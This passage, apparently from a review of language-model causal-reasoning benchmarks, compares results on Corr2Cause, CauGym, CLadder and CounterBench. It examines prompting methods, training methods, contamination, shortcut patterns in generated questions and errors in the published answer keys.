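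A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested several of these models on Corr2Cause without fine-tuning. In one condition, a single prompt named the steps of the PC algorithm. In the other, the model got a separate prompt for each of four stages, and a simple program passed the results from one stage to the next.

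| F1 score | One prompt | Four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 66.28 | 83.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.57 | 79.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 48.56 | 65.33 |

In the four-prompt version, o3-mini made almost no mistakes in finding the links (an F1 of 1.00) and the colliders (0.99), and few in directing the remaining arrows (0.95). Its score fell most in the last stage, to 0.84, where it had to decide whether the claim held in every remaining graph.

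Memorization is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Corr2Cause has been public since 2023, so models may have been trained on its questions, but the published answers are yes-or-no labels, and remembering those would not help a model produce the right links and colliders in its reasoning. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used only the original questions, so their study does not show whether o3-mini would keep its score if the claims were reworded or the variables renamed.

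Scores depend on the prompt as well as the model. Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Structured Thinking Matters*, tested Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. It scored 32.71 on the plain yes-or-no question and 48.26 when it first had to turn the description into a list of links. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, got 34.5 from the same model with its reasoning mode switched off. That is about the same as the score from Sun's plain prompt, which may therefore have elicited little reasoning. Naming the PC algorithm in a prompt also instructs the model to assume faithfulness. Without that assumption, "no" is a defensible answer to every question, so some of the gain from such prompts may come from making the question clearer.

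Roy and Parbhoo report a low score for a newer reasoning model, GLM-5.1, which scored 34.2 when it answered directly and 93.2 with their method of simpler questions. Both scores should be treated with caution. Roy and Parbhoo say the test set has 7,524 questions, but it has 1,162, and 7,524 is the number of five-variable training questions in Corr2Cause. They also report two accuracies, 97.1% and 94.1%, for what seems to be the same run.

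The evidence from o3-mini is stronger, and it overturns the conclusion that language models in general perform close to chance on this task. It also underestimates what current models can do, since o3-mini dates from early 2025 and much more capable models have appeared since.

### CauGym and the claim that trained skill is brittle

The perturbation results could still mean that causal skills learned in training depend on the wording of the training questions. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) offers evidence against this from a different task. Each question in its dataset, CauGym, gives the causal graph and the relevant probabilities, and the model must calculate the size of an effect. The questions cover seven quantities, including the average effect of a treatment, its effect on those who received it, and the probability that a cause was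 necessary for an outcome. Some variables have realistic names, and others have random four-letter strings as names.

Chen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model in several ways, after a short preparatory round that taught it the basics. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 3,500 worked solutions. In online reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for a correct final answer in the right format. The best version, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 93.5% on CaLM, an existing test of the same seven quantities, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3.

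They also altered the CaLM questions in five ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The reinforcement-learning column averages the results of two similar methods.

| Test | After preparation only | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CaLM | 51 | 70 | 93 |
| Reworded | 47 | 62 | 86 |
| Name of the quantity left out | 34 | 40 | 90 |
| Confounder present | 39 | 54 | 84 |
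| Two irrelevant facts added | 50 | 66 | 90 |
| Two necessary facts removed | 52 | 54 | 82 |

The confounder test is the most informative of these because the model has to reweight the observed rates, as in the hospital example. Without a confounder, it can often get the right answer by subtracting one rate from another. In the last test, the correct response is to say that information is missing, which the prompt gave as an option.

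Supervised fine-tuning was fragile here too. When the question no longer named the quantity to calculate, the fine-tuned model's score fell by about 30 points, compared with only about 3 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Two other methods, which trained the model on fixed sets of good and bad solutions, improved it only slightly. The brittleness that Jin and colleagues found seems to depend heavily on the training method, plausibly because supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing the text of a solution, while reinforcement learning rewards any route to the right answer. But Chen and colleagues did not train on Corr2Cause, so applying their results to it is an inference from one causal task to another.

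The comparison with o3 is less convincing. Chen and colleagues generated their training questions by the same method as CaLM's, so their model had practiced on similar questions, and the test uses conventions that an outsider would not guess. In their worked example, "appearance" is high in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and in 5.11% of cases with high congestion, and there is no confounder. The question is whether, in the cases with low congestion, appearance would have been *more* likely to be high if congestion had been high. In plain English the answer is no, but the answer key has "yes" and 0.3847 because it subtracts the hypothetical rate from the actual one. The six models without CauGym training scored between 18% and 32% on questions about this quantity, while o3 scored 84% on questions about average treatment effects. Some of the trained model's lead must come from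 having learned the convention.

The shared generator also limits the robustness results, which show that the skill survives changes to familiar kinds of problem but not that it extends to new kinds. Dai and colleagues tested whether it does by training other models on CauGym's data and giving them Corr2Cause, where the graph is unknown. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 32.3 to 39.4, and two other small models gained 5 and 8 points. They used supervised fine-tuning, which held up worse in the CauGym tests, so reinforcement learning might transfer better. Dai and colleagues' own training set is more varied, with 18 types of question written in symbols, computer code and ordinary prose. None of these questions involves inferring a graph from correlations, yet training on them raised Qwen3-4B's score on Corr2Cause to 47.7 with its reasoning mode switched off.

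## CLadder: a test of calculating causal effects and counterfactuals

Each CLadder question describes a causal graph and gives some probabilities in words, and the model has to calculate whether an effect is positive or negative. In Corr2Cause, by contrast, the model is given correlations and has to judge claims about the graph. Zhijing Jin, who led the work on Corr2Cause, published CLadder with a partly different team, also in 2023.

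A program writes each question by picking a graph, a type of question and a set of probabilities, calculating the answer, and turning the problem into a short story about, say, vaccination or alarm clocks. The story opens by ruling out any causes it doesn't mention. Every answer is "yes" or "no", so guessing scores about 50%.

### Three sample questions

The ten question types span Pearl's three levels. *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) reprints one question from each level. In the association question, a husband sets the alarm on 73% of occasions. On 40% of all occasions he sets it and it rings, and on 10% he doesn't set it and it rings anyway. The alarm therefore rings 0.40/0.73 = 55% of the time when he sets it and 0.10/0.27 = 37% of the time when he doesn't, so ringing is more likely when he sets it.

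The intervention question is whether a manager's signature on a termination letter will *decrease* an employee's chance of being fired. The CEO's decision is a confounder because it influences both the signature and the firing.

| | Fired if unsigned | Fired if signed |
|---|---|---|
| CEO decides to fire (26% of cases) | 43% | 81% |
| CEO decides not to fire (74%) | 63% | 98% |

As with the hospital's drug, the solution is to weight the two differences by how common each case is: 0.26 × 0.38 + 0.74 × 0.35 = 0.36. The signature raises the chance of being fired, so the answer is "no". The published solution swaps the two weights and gets 0.38, which doesn't change the answer.

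In the counterfactual question, a person takes either the stairs or the elevator, which affects a penguin's mood, and both the choice and the mood affect whether the penguin dies. The task is to say whether "my decision" negatively affects the penguin's survival *through* its mood. Penguins are happy 57% of the time if the person takes the stairs and 22% if they take the elevator. With the stairs, 60% of happy penguins and 28% of sad ones die. Switching to the elevator therefore lowers the risk of death through mood by 0.35 × 0.32, or 11 percentage points. The answer key has "yes", which is right only if "my decision" means taking the stairs, and the question doesn't specify this. The arithmetic in the published solution also doesn't follow the solution's own formula.

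It is unclear how common such flaws are. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) recomputed the answers to 8,365 CLadder questions and found that only 60 disagreed with the answer key. But this check would miss a question whose English doesn't match its formula, so even a perfect reasoner might not score 100%.

### Rising scores

CLadder came with a prompt called CausalCoT (causal chain of thought), which takes a model through six steps, starting with extracting the causal graph and identifying the type of question. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.03% to 70.40% in the original study. When they tested it on the newer GPT-4o, accuracy fell slightly, from 82.0% to 79.6%. Accuracy reached 90.8% when GPT-4o instead wrote a program that used a causal inference library. Most of that gain came on counterfactual questions, which suggests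 that GPT-4o often understood a problem well enough to set it up but couldn't solve it unaided.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's public program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% correctly, GPT-4 71.0%, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning 94.7%.

Knowledge of the subject matter explains little of this. Shrestha and colleagues made two altered versions of 1,000 questions. One replaced the effect with something unrelated, so that smoking influenced ice cream sales, for example, and the other replaced both cause and effect with random four-letter words. Averaged over 13 models, accuracy was 77.3% on the original questions, 75.9% with unrelated effects and 74.2% with random words. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, dropped from 64.9% to 53.8%, but the reasoning model o3-mini scored between 86% and 87% on all three sets. A model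 that only recited facts about smoking would have done much worse on the altered questions. However, the numbers and most of the phrasing stayed the same, so a model could still have used patterns in those.

### Patterns in the generated questions

A model can't have memorized newly generated questions, but contamination is still possible. If the training data included earlier questions from the same program, the model may have learned patterns that recur in every question the program generates. CLadder's questions have been public since 2023, and many copies are online. Shrestha and colleagues asked models to complete three partial questions and none could, but a model can learn a pattern without remembering any question word for word.

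To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, whether words like "increase" or "not" occurred, and the first, second and last probabilities. It scored 86.8% without any description of the graph. They also fine-tuned four open language models on CLadder questions and their yes-or-no answers. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52% and 64%. After 2,000 examples they all scored above 80%, and after 16,000 above 94%.

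For questions about the average effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities given nearly always produces the right answer, even when the question includes up to seven.

Depending on the graph, this comparison is either a shortcut or the correct calculation. Comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients is correct if the hospital assigns its drug by coin toss, but gives the wrong answer if doctors choose who gets it. However, a confounded question in CLadder usually lists the rates separately for each group, as in the termination letter example. For the hospital, the first two numbers might be the recovery rates of severe cases, 40% without the drug and 50% with it. Comparing only these ignores the mild cases but still gives the right answer, because the drug helps both groups equally. If the drug helped severe cases by 10 points and harmed mild ones by 20,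 the average effect would be −5 points and the shortcut would fail. The shortcut's success on CLadder implies that the program rarely produces such cases.

Clarke and colleagues found other patterns in the program's code. In questions about collider bias, the answer to "does X affect Y?" is always "no", and the answer to "does X *not* affect Y?" is always "yes". These answers are correct, since the correlation in the question is misleading, but a model could learn them from the word "not". Clarke and colleagues also object that some answers follow from the graph whatever the probabilities are, which they count as a shortcut. For example, if X and Y only share an effect, X cannot influence Y. This objection is weaker, because someone who understood the graph would also answer by noticing that no arrows lead from X to Y.

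### Removing information from the questions

Clarke and colleagues then removed the background, the description of the graph, or both from the questions, which lowered the scores of five frontier models by between 0.6 and 4.2 points. They conclude that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning, which would need this information.

Strictly speaking, they are right that an effect can't be calculated without the graph, as the example of the second hospital shows. But CLadder's questions tend to list exactly the probabilities that the correct formula needs, so a competent reader could often guess the graph from them. About a quarter of the questions are only about how common an outcome is or whether two things are correlated, and these need no causal graph. The small drop is therefore mainly a problem for the test, because it means that a high score doesn't show that a model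 can use a causal graph.

In a harsher version, the researchers removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% that Clarke and colleagues expected from guessing, but that baseline is too low. Suppose a model knows only that 90% of untreated patients recover and must say whether the drug improves recovery. It should answer "no", because few drugs could improve on 90%. If both rates were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, guessing this way would be right 75% of the time on average. With no probabilities, a model can still guess from the story, since the program tends to give each story's effects a fixed direction. The collider-bias answers never depended on the numbers. A model that calculates when it has the numbers and guesses sensibly when it doesn't would therefore also beat 50%.

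Deleting single words produced the most striking failures. In one question that GPT-5.2 answered correctly in all 100 runs, removing "hard" from "hard-working" made it wrong nearly every time. It got an almost identical question right in only 8% of runs. This is good evidence that its answers to these questions were unreliable, but the researchers tested GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The questions were about how common an outcome is overall. Answering them requires a weighted average, which is hard to calculate without writing anything down. GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% on that type of question without reasoning and 99.1% with it.

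### Do the models use the shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues consider it most likely that frontier models do well on CLadder because they have learned its superficial patterns. If so, the models should do best where the patterns are easiest to learn. Their own results, as percentages of correct answers, allow a check:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
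|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common an outcome is | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| Explaining away | 92.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Choice of what to hold fixed | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Effect on those treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Direct effect | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
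| Indirect effect | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All questions | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

Deterministic counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a system without chance. The random forest does no better than guessing on them, while both reasoning models score over 93%. On collider bias questions, the random forest is always right because the answer depends on a single word, but GPT-5.6 Sol scores only 69.7% and GPT-5.2 with reasoning only 58.6%. If the models had picked up the program's subtle patterns, they would probably have picked up this one too, since it is the easiest.

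The gain from writing out steps also counts against the shortcut explanation, because a learned association between phrasing and answers should need no written steps. GPT-5.5 gains 13 points overall when it writes out steps, although its training data is the same either way. It gains only about 3 points on average treatment effects, where comparing two numbers is enough, but about 24 on both correlations, which require division, and deterministic counterfactuals.

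CLadder's "easy" and "hard" sets provide a further check. Both use the same stories, but the program reverses the direction of the effects between them. A model that had memorized each story's answer would do well on one set and badly on the other. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy set and 94.5% on the hard one.

None of this rules out contamination. Language models can learn patterns that the random forest's features don't capture, and Clarke and colleagues cite another team's report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. Exposure to the questions could also have taught models to do the calculations properly, as training on CauGym seems to have done for a smaller model. The audit does show that a score of 87% on CLadder is not, by itself, evidence of causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing language models with a simple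 classifier trained on the same public data, or keeping the generator private.

### Chance-level scores on CounterBench

If the models had learned to reason causally, their skill should transfer to other tests. Clarke and colleagues tested them on CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with made-up variable names and phrasing similar to CLadder's. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, when guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%.

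This would mean that GPT-5.5 is no better at counterfactuals than GPT-3.5, which seems implausible because GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals and GPT-3.5 scored 52.1%. Uniform results near 50% can have other causes. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, and a model that gave the same answer to every question would score about 50%. The answer key may also rely on conventions that the questions don't state. Clarke and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

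Most models also scored near chance when CounterBench was new, but a prompt that led them through each problem step by step, with backtracking, consistently improved their scores. The answer key therefore seems to follow some rule that models can apply, and the low scores depend at least partly on how the models are prompted. Why GPT-5.5's own reasoning didn't help remains unexplained.

The other CounterBench results don't fit the shortcut explanation well either. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. It was at chance on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals, so it had presumably found surface patterns that CounterBench shares with other CLadder questions. Fine-tuning on CLadder raised the four open models' scores from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. Learning CLadder's patterns therefore raises scores on CounterBench, but the frontier models show no such rise.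 Clarke and colleagues themselves note that frontier models don't seem to rely on the same combination of features as the random forest or the fine-tuned models.

### Changed numbers and correct formulas

A better way to test for learned patterns is to alter a question so that the model must recalculate. Xu and colleagues did this in *RE-IMAGINE* by adding a sentence that replaced one of the probabilities, such as "suppose the probability is 0.46 instead". Accuracy fell by about 20% for the best models they tested from the GPT, Llama and Phi families. Adding irrelevant information reduced accuracy less.

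They take such drops as a sign that models rely partly on recall. But their prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", and the altered questions need an extra step, so the drop may partly reflect how hard it is to calculate without writing anything down. The new number also doesn't always change the answer. In their example about an alarm clock, a husband's indirect effect through his wife goes from −0.29 to −0.21, so the answer to whether he has a positive effect is "no" in both versions, and a model that ignored the change would still be right. The test would be more informative if it used only changes that reverse the answer and let reasoning models work through the questions before answering.

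A yes-or-no score can also hide correct reasoning. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, asked four small models to write the formula for each CLadder question. A word-for-word comparison with the answer key marked 58% of Mistral-7B's formulas as correct, while a program that checked for mathematical equivalence marked 94% as correct. The program marked 90% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's formulas as correct, although the same model got only 55.7% of the yes-or-no answers right in Clarke and colleagues' tests. The prompts and questions differed, but the gap suggests that small models often identify the right quantity to calculate and then fail to calculate it.

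The 94% may be too high, because whether two formulas are equivalent depends on the graph. Most of the matches the program found replaced an action, do(X), with an observation of X. In the hospital example, this is valid if treatment is assigned at random, but it makes the helpful drug look harmful if doctors choose who gets it. He and colleagues had the models supply a graph along with the formula, and their method allows the program to use that graph. A model that left out the arrow from severity to treatment could then have its formula marked correct even though it confused correlation with causation.
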